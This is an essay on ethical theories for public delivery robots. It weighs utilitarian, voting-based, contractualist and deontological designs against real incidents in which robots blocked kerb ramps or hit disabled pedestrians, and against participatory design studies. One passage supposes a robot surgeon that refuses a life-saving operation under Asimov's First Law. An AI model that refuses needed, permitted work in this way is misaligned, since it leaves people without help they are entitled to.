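Harsanyi proved from these premises that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when its sum of individual utilities, measured on suitably chosen scales, is higher.

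A simple case with two people shows where the adding comes from. Ann is a customer and Bob uses a wheelchair, and each can have either a good day or a bad one. Suppose we toss a fair coin to decide. Under plan A, heads gives both of them a good day and tails gives both a bad one. Under plan B, heads gives only Ann a good day and tails gives only Bob a good day. Each of them has a 50% chance of a good day under either plan, so the plans are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. By ex-ante Pareto, they are therefore equally good morally. Writing V for moral value, this means

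½V(both good) + ½V(both bad) = ½V(only Ann good) + ½V(only Bob good)

If we set the value of two bad days at zero, this becomes

V(both good) = V(only Ann good) + V(only Bob good)

So the value of helping both is the value of helping Ann plus the value of helping Bob. This doesn't imply that Ann and Bob matter equally, so Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no moral difference who has the good day and who has the bad one.

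Plan A guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equally well off, whereas plan B guarantees that one of them has a good day and the other a bad one. Someone moved by Rawls's objection may think this inequality makes plan B worse. Anyone who thinks so must reject one of Harsanyi's premises, most obviously ex-ante Pareto. Some critics accept ex-ante Pareto when the outcomes are certain and reject it when they involve risk. That position is defensible, but it means calling one prospect worse than another even though it isn't worse for anyone.

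Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities need not be amounts of well-being. They are numbers that reflect how good different gambles are for a person. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Total utility is then about 4.5 if two people have 5 units of well-being each, but about 3.2 if one has 10 and the other has none. Adding up utilities in this way gives priority to the worse off, so Harsanyi's premises are compatible with prioritarianism. To get to utilitarianism, he also needs the claim that a moderate amount of well-being for certain is no better for someone than a 50–50 gamble between twice as much and nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge that this is hard to believe at first sight, but they suggest an indirect argument for it.

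In his second argument, which applies more directly to the robot, Harsanyi imagined a sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. Among the 1,005 people in the example, that observer would gain about 0.7 units on average (700 ÷ 1,005), and would accept the robot if they cared only about the average. Rawls also asked people to imagine choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought that they would refuse to gamble with their basic interests. Real wheelchair users already know that they are among the five, so neither thought experiment describes their situation.

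Neither argument protects people the team leaves out. Harsanyi's premises refer to "everyone" without specifying who that includes. A team could count only its thousand customers, satisfy every premise, and get a total of +1,000.

### Would it be fairer to let people vote?

A team that distrusts its own judgement about welfare might ask the public instead. The largest attempt so far was the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) uses more than 18 million of these choices, made by 1.3 million people. Its method estimates how much weight each voter gives to the features of an outcome, such as who would die, and averages the weights across all voters. A car could use the average to score its options and pick the best.

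Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging people's preferences gives a minority less than its share. They analysed a population of two groups, in which all members of a group have the same preferences, and looked only at cases where the groups disagree.

To illustrate the result with the pavement robot, suppose 80% of voters care only about speed and 20% care only about clear pavements. If we write each group's weights as (speed, clear pavement), the majority has (1, 0), the minority has (0, 1), and the average is (0.8, 0.2). When one option is faster and the other leaves the pavement clearer, the minority wins only if its option is more than four times as far ahead on clearance as it is behind on speed. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority wins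 about 16% of these disputes, although it makes up 20% of voters.

With averaging, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes when its preferences are further from the majority's, which is when it most needs protection. Feffer and colleagues measure disagreement by the angle between the two groups' sets of weights. In this example the angle is 90 degrees, so the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options. If it were 150 degrees, the 20% minority would win only about 6% of disputes.

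Those figures assume that everyone votes honestly, but the majority can do better still by misreporting its preferences. In the example, it could report weights of about (0.97, −0.25), as if it slightly preferred blocked pavements. The average weight on clear pavements would then be 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, so the robot would ignore the pavement, and the minority could not improve its position by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the voting reaches a stable point, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. There may be no stable point if the groups are close to equal in size and nearly opposite in their views.

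The shortfall under honest voting seems more worrying for robot designers than the result under strategic voting, because it occurs even when nobody tries to manipulate the average. To manipulate it, Moral Machine visitors would have needed to know how everyone else was voting, and they could only choose between pictures, not enter weights directly. The honest-voting result does depend on a simplified model that treats groups as uniform, which real groups never are, but Feffer and colleagues say the problem persists when preferences vary within a group.

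Averaging people's honest preferences is still better than having the public vote on each dispute separately, because a 20% minority would lose every vote. Taking the median weight on each feature, instead of the mean, removes the incentive to lie but lets the majority win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues also consider picking one voter at random and following that person's preferences. In their model this gives the minority exactly 20% of the influence and gives nobody a reason to lie, but a random choice would be an odd way to decide where a robot may park. They conclude that better voting rules won't be enough, and that people with conflicting values need ways to argue and reach an understanding.

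Every voter in this model also has the same influence, however much they have at stake. A utilitarian can reasonably say that this makes the customers-versus-wheelchairs problem worse, because voting leaves out how much each person would lose, and counting that would have protected the five when their losses were large.

### Justifying the robot to each person

Contractualists reject adding up happiness at all. According to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. To decide whether someone's rejection is reasonable, we compare the objections that different people could make. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) lists three conditions that an objection must meet.

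- It must be personal. A wheelchair user can object that she can't cross the road, but not that robots spoil the character of the city.
- It must be individual. A thousand customers can't pool their small gains into one large objection.
- It must be generic. The objection has to hold for anyone in the same position, such as anyone who needs the ramp, and can't depend on one person's peculiar tastes.

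The robot fails this test because the strongest individual objection to letting it block ramps is a loss of 60 units, while the strongest objection to forbidding it is a customer's loss of 1 unit. Even a million customers would not change that comparison, so the test provides a protection that extra weight for the worse off could not.

The same feature can make contractualism too strict. If a robot took 2 units from one person and gave 1 unit to each of a thousand others, the one person would still have the strongest objection, despite a net gain of 998. The theory looks stranger still when both sides face serious losses. If one person stands to lose 60 units and a thousand others stand to lose 59 each, a contractualist who only compares individuals must side with the one. Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties between equally serious claims, but these claims are not quite equal. Most people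 would want a middle position, such as capping what any one person may lose and then choosing the option with the highest total among those that respect the cap.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have turned the test into a procedure that software could follow. In their example, one person has secretly smoked a cigarette, and a household robot must either tell that person's partner or keep quiet. Each value at stake has a weight for each person, and the software ignores weights below 2. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3. The partner's autonomy has a weight of 2, because someone who knows about the smoking can make better-informed choices. Since 3 is greater than 2, the robot keeps quiet. It would still keep quiet if ten more relatives wanted to know, each with a weight of 2, because the software never adds the weights together.

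This changes how the robot combines people's concerns, but someone still has to decide whom to count and what to measure. In the example, the decision affects two people, and a programmer who overlooked a third would silence that person just as effectively as a utilitarian would. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights, or that software would infer them from the context. If people could set their own weights, a single person could block almost anything by exaggerating how much they mind, whereas averaging is open to manipulation by a large group.

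The question of standing arises again with another contractualist robot. In *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent*, Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2025) describe Sweepy, a cleaning robot that combines preset norms with feedback from its users. In simulations it learned to adapt to individual users' preferences, which they present as an advantage over utilitarian and deontological designs. This may be enough for a vacuum cleaner in a private flat. On a public pavement, the feedback would come from customers, and a wheelchair user who wasn't one would have to rely on the preset norms.

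### Do people trust a contractualist robot more?

Gil-Buitrago, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2026), in *Does Contractualism Shape Trust and Perceived Agency in Social Robots?*, compared how people see robots and humans that make decisions on utilitarian, deontological or contractualist grounds. Participants judged the agents' moral trustworthiness, reliability, moral agency, complexity and intentionality. They saw contractualist agents as more reliable, more morally trustworthy and more like moral agents than utilitarian ones, and as more reliable than deontological ones. Two of the three researchers had helped to build Sweepy, so a replication by another group would be useful.

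Other research supports the part about utilitarianism. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with more than 2,600 participants. People trusted moral advice from an AI less than from a human, especially when the AI based it on utilitarian principles.

The evidence is mixed. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants preferred utilitarian choices to deontological ones when a car had to sacrifice either one person or several. Malle's participants also expected robots to sacrifice one person for the good of many. The type of decision may explain some of the difference. In a driving emergency, someone will die whatever the car does, so saving more people looks like the least bad option. But when a companion robot weighs one family member's interests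 against another's, people may reasonably worry that it will one day decide against them.

Even a large, consistent preference for contractualist robots would not show that the robots treat minorities well. An average trust score is also an aggregate, and wheelchair users make up a small part of most samples. If a team chose its ethical theory by average trust, people who don't need the ramps would decide how much the ramps matter.

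## What happened to people whom robot designers had not consulted?

Robot designers are seldom typical of the people who have to live with robots. In 2016 Cheon and Su interviewed roboticists who build humanoid robots about their values. According to Colombino and colleagues in *Ethical Design of a Robot Platform for Disabled Employees*, the interviews showed that an engineering background influences roboticists' views on design. Designers need engineering knowledge, but a team of people with similar lives will tend to overlook the same things. For example, an engineer who can step off a kerb anywhere has little reason to notice how much some people depend on the ramp at the corner.

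Food delivery robots first appeared on the pavements of Los Angeles in late 2018, and within a year disabled pedestrians elsewhere were reporting trouble with similar machines. It is often hard to tell whether the designers had failed to consider these pedestrians or had considered them but given more weight to other people's interests.

### Two encounters with Starship robots

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street. A delivery robot from Starship Technologies was blocking the ramp she needed to get back onto the pavement. In an article quoted in Girma's *The robots occupying our sidewalks* (2020), Ackerman described climbing the kerb beside the ramp "in a panic". Climbing a kerb jolts her painfully, and she could have got stuck halfway up. After she wrote about it on Twitter, the company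 briefly took the robot out of service. Some people accused her of "whining", since no car had hit her.

Pennsylvania has since defined delivery robots as pedestrians, and lets them travel at up to 12 miles per hour and weigh up to 500 pounds unloaded. A robot now seems to have as good a legal claim to the ramp as Ackerman does. Disabled activists protested for such ramps in the 1960s and 1970s, and later used the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 to make cities install them.

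Haben Girma, a deaf-blind disability rights lawyer, met a Starship robot in Mountain View, California, about six months after Ackerman's article. The city council had voted on 5 May 2020 to allow the robots. Girma and her guide dog overtook the robot, stopped about 10 feet ahead and turned round to see what it would do. It stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. Girma could walk around it, but a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement might have been stuck.

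She also thought that deliveries without human contact might help blind people during the pandemic, so she tried Starship's app with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader. The app didn't work with it, so she couldn't order anything from the robots she had to share the pavement with.

Starship may have left blind customers out of its assessment by never trying the app with a screen reader, or it may have found the problem and put off the repair because other priorities outweighed those customers' needs. Girma's account is compatible with both explanations, and Ackerman's leaves the same doubt about wheelchair users.

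Toronto took the most drastic approach. In 2021 it banned delivery robots from all pavements and bike lanes, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. A ban keeps robots off the ramps, but it also takes away whatever good the robots do, including for disabled people who find it hard to get to the shops.

### The collision in West Hollywood

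On 12 September 2025 Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept swerving into his path. He accelerated to get around it, the robot braked, and he ran into it. He said his scooter had been malfunctioning ever since, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*.

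Serve explained that its software was supposed to predict where pedestrians were going and give way to them, but had instead put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person nearby and stopped, which the company called its "fail-safe state".

Stopping is a sensible default for a machine that might run someone over, but it works less well on a pavement, where a stationary robot is an obstacle. Chaney hit a robot that had just stopped, Girma had to walk around one, and Ackerman's whole problem was that the robot stood still. An engineer who scores only the risk of impact would give a robot parked on a ramp a nearly perfect score, even if it blocked someone's way.

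Serve said that it designs and tests its robots to move safely around wheelchairs and other mobility devices, and that it regretted failing to do so. If so, the company considered disabled pedestrians like Chaney but misjudged how its robot would affect them. It is unclear whether anyone who rides a scooter took part in the tests. Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, which the company could have consulted.

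Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, along with death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision. More than 2,900 people liked the comment "I'm on the robots side" under a local television station's post. On Chaney's own social media account, more than 7,300 liked a comment objecting that taxpayers pay for the pavements. A company that judged public opinion by online reactions could have concluded that people supported the robots or opposed them, depending on which page it read.

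Three months later Burk Chun, one of Serve's founders, told Fortune (2025) that "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." She added that more people will walk next to a Serve robot than will ever get a delivery from one. The imaginary sum of a thousand customers against five wheelchair users leaves out these many passers-by, who get no groceries and sometimes have to step aside. Each of them loses very little, but enough of them could tip the total against the robot.

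### Chicago's pilot

Chicago had a chance to find out who would be affected before the robots arrived. In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a two-year pilot programme. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022), a working group had concluded that a small trial would keep Chicago competitive with other large cities. The transport commissioner wanted to know whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The announcement does not name the group's members or mention disabled people, though it promises "accessible food delivery". The group may have overlooked wheelchair users, or considered them and thought the risk small enough for a trial. The council approved the pilot that September.

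Coco Robotics began deliveries in December 2024. When a council committee considered extending its permit in May 2025, the licensing department said the extra two years would allow more time to "test the viability" of the business (McDevitt, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, 2025). Serve followed in September 2025, delivering in 14 neighbourhoods (Axios, *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, 2025).

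Josh Robertson, a resident of the North Side, was pleased at first. "I'm a Star Wars fan," he told CBS News. Then he came across a robot with bright headlights while walking with his family, and they all got out of its way. He started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot, publish its findings on safety and accessibility, and discuss them at a public hearing. By late November more than 800 people had signed.

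The most common complaint was that robots stopped in the middle of pavements and crossings. Robertson also received reports from people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Anthony Jonas, who signed the petition, needed stitches after he turned a corner near his flat, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag.

Coco and Serve answered that they track safety issues and follow the city's rules, and that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. Coco offered to meet Robertson. In 2025 the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago's pavements, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. Some of those incidents were apparently attacks on the robots, three of which had been flipped over and another of which had ended up in a canal.

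Robertson, by contrast, says he has received around 850 incident reports through a form attached to his petition. The two figures aren't comparable, because the city requires the companies to report injuries, whereas anyone can fill in Robertson's form, and annoyed people are the most likely to do so. His figure is therefore a poor guide to how often things go wrong. But an injury log is of little use for measuring access, because a robot can block a ramp without injuring anybody. If Ackerman had waited in the road until the robot moved, the log would have contained nothing about her.

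One man said that he needed stitches and a tetanus injection after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to catch a bus. A Serve representative said that the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him.

In early 2026 both companies asked to expand across the city's 1st Ward. The ward's alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents, and 83.7% of those who responded strongly disagreed with the plan, WBEZ reported. He refused the expansion but let Coco stay in the small area it already served.

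In this survey, the majority outvoted the companies and any customers who wanted the robots. The result suited wheelchair users who feared for the ramps, but it depended on neighbours who disliked the robots for other reasons. If most residents had enjoyed having dinner delivered by robot, the same survey would have gone against the wheelchair users.

In March, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each shattered a glass bus shelter within a few days of each other. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, Robertson says he was thankful that nobody had been standing behind the glass. Coco called its crash "rare" and "isolated", the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Mayor Brandon Johnson said that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what worked and what needed improvement. That describes a pilot fairly,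 but it doesn't explain why pedestrians should bear the risk.

Chicago has let the pilot continue, and it ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. In September 2026 a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement at the start of their daily routes, and a runner filmed them. The company told ABC7 Chicago (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026) that a deployment error had made several robots change route at once. It apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes, fixed the routing and added safeguards.

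Passers-by have also begun to object to being filmed. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly. In October two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations*. Unlike customers, who can read the terms of service before ordering, passers-by cannot choose whether to be filmed.

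Other places are still deciding, and they disagree. Glendale, near Los Angeles, where the robots were already a common sight, voted 3–2 for a moratorium until officials could learn who was operating them and how they affected the community, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. Culver City, also near Los Angeles, approved a one-year pilot on 10 August 2026. In Britain, the walking charity Living Streets complains in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026) that robots are operating in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol and elsewhere without any explicit law, and some without even the local authority's consent. In those places, there may have been no public assessment at all.

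### Who gains from the robots?

The case for the robots is stronger than the videos suggest. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that Jonas Pierce of Coco told the council it makes no sense to send a two-ton car less than a mile with a one-pound burrito. Cars are far more dangerous to pedestrians than a 5-mile-per-hour robot, and disabled people breathe the exhaust too. If each robot delivery replaced a car journey, a utilitarian might well accept some inconvenience on the pavement, provided the robots kept off the ramps.

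How often that happens is not clear. Efrain Berrocal, who coordinates deliveries for a Chicago bicycle courier service, thinks the robots may threaten traditional couriers. A robot that replaces a bicycle doesn't reduce exhaust emissions, and it takes work from the cyclist. La Spata doubted that there was always "an accurate accounting of the impacts and the benefits". This is a good objection even for someone willing to add them up.

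Some benefits go directly to disabled people. In April 2026 Coco announced that it would send the obstacle data its robots collect to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, so that users can learn of hazards in real time (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). This is an improvement on an app that a blind customer couldn't use. But it doesn't help a wheelchair user at a blocked ramp, and a company that counted "disabled people" as one group could use the benefit to blind people to hide the harm to wheelchair users.

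### What people with mobility disabilities asked for

For a study published in 2024, university researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and eight robot practitioners, four from industry and four from universities. They then held four workshops, each pairing one disabled person with one practitioner to design a public robot. The interviews and workshops took place by video call, so participants mostly reacted to pictures and descriptions.

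All 15 disabled participants said that kerb ramps were irreplaceable and worried that robots would make them scarcer. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one pavement. Getting out of a robot's way can be much harder than it looks to someone on foot. One participant's wheelchair sinks into wet grass, and another feared that if she left the pavement she might not be able to get back onto it. Three pointed out that a robot that stops to let them pass may stop where they need to go, and changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort and careful steering.

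Their requests were specific enough to build:

- A robot should have a way to get off the pavement, and passers-by should be able to make it move with a button or a spoken command.
- It should show that it has detected a wheelchair, and allow for the fact that a wheelchair moves differently from a person walking.
- If it breaks down and no operator is available, it should tell bystanders how to disable it and move it aside.

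The practitioners explained why companies often miss such things. An engineer at a large company said her employer always put "high impact, low effort tasks first", and that accessibility work can lose out when a company measures impact by the number of people affected.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that people were counted but lost out to a larger group. The company's measure, like a simple vote, counts only how many people are on each side. The engineer worked on home robots, so her account does not prove that delivery companies set priorities the same way.

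A product manager at a start-up said that some start-ups don't know the proper compliance steps exist, and that others know but would run out of money before building their first robot if they followed them. A safety engineer added that companies hope to persuade regulators not to shut them down after something goes wrong. Yet all eight practitioners thought companies should involve disabled people early, and several warned that adding accessibility later is harder.

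The workshops showed that even well-meaning practitioners can miss what matters to a user. Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair and has limited use of her hands, wanted a robot to fetch groceries in a shop. Michael, a roboticist, asked how long the task took her now. She said she could get five items in about 20 minutes with human help, and Michael admitted that a robot would be slower. Adrianne said three times as long would be fine, because she disliked inconveniencing people by asking for help. A team that gave heavy weight to speed would have rejected the robot she wanted.

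In another workshop, Lily, who walks with canes, asked for a cargo robot that could change its height, because bending down might make her lose her balance. Bella, a researcher, worried that a robot that changed shape would frighten older people. Lily insisted, and the feature stayed. She may well have been right, but no older person was there to comment.

The four pairs designed the cargo carrier, the grocery fetcher, a guide for crossing roads and a snow plough for pavements. None designed a robot to deliver restaurant meals. Of those interviewed, 80% were interested in using delivery robots, but they thought that delivery alone was not enough to benefit disabled people.

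The researchers acknowledge that four pairs are too few to show what disabled people in general want. They also warn that companies might use accessible features to justify putting robots on pavements where some disabled people don't want them at all. Improving how the robots behave would address Ackerman's complaint about the ramp, but not the objection that private companies are taking up public space.

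### When managers speak for their employees

A design process can leave people out even when everyone involved is thinking about them. Colombino's team at the research company Naver Labs worked with a Korean business that employs more than 200 people with cognitive and developmental disabilities in a bakery, print shop, flower shop and other units. The team wanted to design a robot platform that would improve these employees' working lives.

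Two researchers watched the business for three days and interviewed its chief executive, managers and educational staff. They did not design the robot with the employees. There was a language barrier, and the managers were reluctant to involve the employees directly, so the researchers accepted that they "would have to make design decisions on their behalf".

The managers had good reason not to give visiting technologists free access to the employees at first, because they were responsible for the employees' emotional and professional wellbeing. They also knew the employees far better than the researchers did. But a manager's view of a good job may differ from an employee's. The business divides its work into simple, repetitive tasks so that it can deliver quickly and usually at a profit. A manager might want a robot that keeps the line moving, while an employee might prefer one that makes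 the day less monotonous. Nobody could know whether these preferences conflicted without asking the employees.

To bring disagreements into the open, the researchers used stories about the future in which stakeholders imagined working with robots, and the stakeholders eventually agreed on a scenario. Colombino and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach and ask who has the moral and practical authority to decide what wellbeing means for someone else. No one had yet built the system when they wrote, so there is no evidence that it helped or harmed anybody. The employees' interests counted, but only as other people described them. Nothing suggests that anyone weighed the employees' wishes and overruled them.

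### Asking before the robots arrive

Consulting people is cheaper before a product exists. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues did this for robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. In *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), they consulted 22 people from three communities with little influence on robot design: six members of the public at a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four researchers interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a short exercise with a robot, while the others watched a video of one. Everyone filled in a worksheet on six topics, including physical safety, data security and equality between users.

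Participants mentioned physical safety but worried more about emotional harm. One pointed out that a user might grow fond of a robot and that the "affection won't be returned". Another imagined how disappointing it would be to explain who you are again to a robot that has supported you. Others worried about children who become attached to a robot while their parents are away.

An engineer who relied on ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, could easily miss these concerns because, according to Axelsson and colleagues, it does not appear to cover psychological and emotional safety. The researchers turned the discussions into four questions for robot developers: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, whom it is built for and with, who owns it and its data, and why the job needs a robot. Glendale's council was still trying to answer the question about ownership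 after the robots had arrived.

The researchers consulted these participants early, before anyone had made a decision that could go against them. But the group was unusual. All three workshops took place at University of Cambridge events, and five participants had doctorates. The researchers did not select people for needing mental health support, so those who might depend most on a wellbeing robot may have been absent.

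## What does deontology give a robot engineer?

The disabled people interviewed about public robots all called kerb ramps irreplaceable. A utilitarian would treat a blocked ramp as a harm that enough satisfied customers could outweigh. A deontologist can hold that wheelchair users have a right to get off the road, so the company has a duty to keep its robots off the ramps. An engineer can build that duty into the robot as a hard constraint, which rules out any action that violates it, however well that action scores otherwise.

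*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) describes a utilitarian car that cannot avoid hitting one of two other cars. To minimize expected harm, it would hit the one with the higher safety rating, which would target people for having bought a safer car. A deontological rule against choosing a target on those grounds would protect them, even if hitting the other car was expected to cause more harm.

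### Turning a duty into software

Philosophers write duties in deontic logic, which adds three operators to ordinary logic. For an action *a*:

- O(a) means that *a* is obligatory.
- F(a) means that *a* is forbidden, which is the same as O(not a).
- P(a) means that *a* is permitted, which is the same as not F(a).

In deontic logic, an engineer can write "Never stop on a ramp" as F(stop on a ramp), where F means forbidden, and "Give way to wheelchairs" as O(give way), where O means obligatory. O(give way) forbids every action that fails to give way. In standard versions of the logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so no action can be both required and forbidden.

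A robot's planner can use such rules as a filter. It lists the possible actions, removes the forbidden ones, and then picks the action with the lowest cost from those that remain. Suppose a delivery robot has to wait before crossing a road, and its cost function counts seconds of delay. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | Delay in seconds | Rule broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the ramp | 5 | Never stop on a ramp | Removed |
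| Cross through traffic | 10 | Never enter moving traffic | Removed |
| Wait on the verge | 25 | None | Chosen |
| Take another route | 300 | None | Kept, but slower |

A large penalty, unlike a hard constraint, lets the robot block a ramp when the alternatives are worse. Suppose the engineer adds a 60-second penalty for blocking a ramp instead of forbidding it. The robot still waits on the verge if there is room, because that counts as 25 seconds. But if the verge is full, waiting on the ramp counts as 65 seconds and the other route as 300, so the robot blocks the ramp. With a hard constraint it would take the other route even if that took an hour, and adding more customers would not change this.

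Hard constraints are also easy to check. Testers can send the robot past a hundred ramps and see whether it ever stops on one, without having to agree on how much a blocked ramp reduces welfare. If the software logs which rule removed which option, an inspector can find out later why the robot took a detour.

Sometimes the filter removes every option, as when a robot's motor fails on a ramp. Stopping is a common fallback, but here the rule forbids it, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. The engineer therefore needs second-best rules for a robot that has already broken a rule, such as to call an operator and tell bystanders how to push it aside. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The simplest deontic logics handle them badly because they distinguish only between ideal behaviour and everything else.

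### When rules conflict

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942). Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must also obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, retell the story of Speedy, a robot on Mercury with orders to fetch vital supplies from a pool. Speedy senses danger there and circles the pool instead. A human breaks the loop by walking into danger, which triggers the First Law.

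If the laws had been strictly ranked, Speedy would have obeyed the order and gone in. It circles because the order was given casually and its makers had strengthened the Third Law, so the order and the Third Law balance. Asimov's laws work as weights here, and Speedy gets stuck much as Winfield's robot did when it had two others to save.

Ranking Asimov's laws doesn't help when one of them conflicts with itself. Sermanet and colleagues imagine a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because the First Law forbids injuring the patient, even though the same law forbids letting the patient die. Goodall suggests that a car following the laws might not brake before a collision, because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

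In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods published a critique of Asimov's laws. *Programmed to do good* (Fink, Maresch and Gartner, 2023) cites their point that the laws often give no definite guidance. Murphy and Woods also proposed replacement laws. The first applies to people and forbids them to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In Zurich, this law would have been more useful than any of Asimov's, because the drone could do nothing about its parachute cord.

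Deontic logic helps engineers find conflicts early. Suppose a robot must leave a ramp when a wheelchair approaches, must not enter the road, and must not reverse towards anyone within a metre. If the road is ahead and people are standing close behind, leaving the ramp is both obligatory and forbidden. A program can search for such cases before the robot goes outside, but the team still has to decide which rule takes priority. Engineers can instead use duties that can be outweighed, as researchers did in an eldercare robot, though this brings back the weighing that hard constraints avoid.

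### What counts as "harm" or "consent"?

Goodall borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a self-driving car encounters a branch across its lane. A sensible driver would check for oncoming traffic and cross the double yellow line, but a car that strictly followed the law would wait until someone cleared the branch. Lawmakers could add an exception, but programmers would then need definitions of words like "obstruction" and "safe" for a car that can never identify objects with complete certainty.

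"Harm" is harder to define. If it includes all pain, a physiotherapy robot can't do its job, but if it includes only injuries that need a doctor, a robot is allowed to jostle people constantly. Engineers usually replace the word with something they can measure, such as the energy of an impact, but a robot that meets an impact limit can still harm wheelchair users by blocking a ramp.

Consent raises similar problems. One of the rule sets that Sermanet and colleagues generated requires a robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". Taken literally, this would stop the robot from doing anything, because asking for consent is an action. A sensible reader would take it to mean asking before touching someone or entering a bedroom. Even then, a microphone can pick up a "yes" but not whether a resident with dementia understood the question or felt able to refuse the machine that brings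 her meals. A team could require the robot to ask each time and to stop at once if she pulls away. Engineers can test both requirements, but neither guarantees that she has consented.

### Whose rules?

Even if every word were clear, people would disagree about which rules belong on the list. Vanderelst and Willems surveyed people to measure this disagreement. Before the survey, they suggested that broad agreement would show that a robot with agreed-on ethical behaviour might be possible, and that widely varying answers would show that ethical behaviour is "a matter of opinion".

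Their survey described a patient called Annie who refuses to take her medicine. In each of eight versions, her refusal would lead to a different non-fatal condition. The conditions ranged in severity from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is equivalent to death. Respondents marked which of 12 robot actions were permissible in each version. Six actions, such as informing her doctor, threatened Annie's privacy, and six, such as physically restraining her, threatened her autonomy.

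Of the 304 people who completed the survey, Vanderelst and Willems kept 223, excluding those who failed a control question or whose internet address was a duplicate or appeared to be outside the United States. Respondents also ranked the actions by how invasive they were. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings scored 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. More than three-quarters of them agreed on whether an action was permissible in about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition. From the areas of agreement, Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules:

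- Always ask the patient again.
- Never restrain her.
- Always take some action if refusing the medicine would lead to acute schizophrenia.
- If the condition is severe, record her decision and inform her doctor or someone she trusts.
- If the condition is less severe, never restrict her autonomy.

An engineer could build most of these, but they don't give clear guidance in the harder cases, because respondents disagreed about the most invasive breaches of privacy and about some restrictions on autonomy when the condition was severe. Vanderelst and Willems expect more agreement about an actual robot in a particular setting, because people would have less to guess. That is plausible, but their survey did not test it. The sample also had a median age of 34 and included nobody over 67, although developers intend care robots largely for older people.

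A deontologist would object to treating such a survey as the source of the rules. Annie would still have had a right not to be restrained even if three-quarters of respondents had approved of restraining her. Disagreement also does not show that ethics is a matter of opinion, since people disagree about many factual questions. The survey is better evidence of which rules people would tolerate and where a design team will need to give reasons.

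### Absolute rules and small risks

A robot that followed the rule "never risk injuring anyone" could never move, because any movement carries some chance of hitting someone. It couldn't stand still on a pavement either, since people might trip over it.

Goodall makes the same point about cars. At 100 kilometres an hour, a loaded lorry takes eight seconds to stop and a car takes three. To be completely safe, a vehicle would have to predict the movements of everything around it for that long. It would also have to dodge every driver who approaches a queue at speed and turns into a free lane at the last moment, and the dodging would itself be dangerous.

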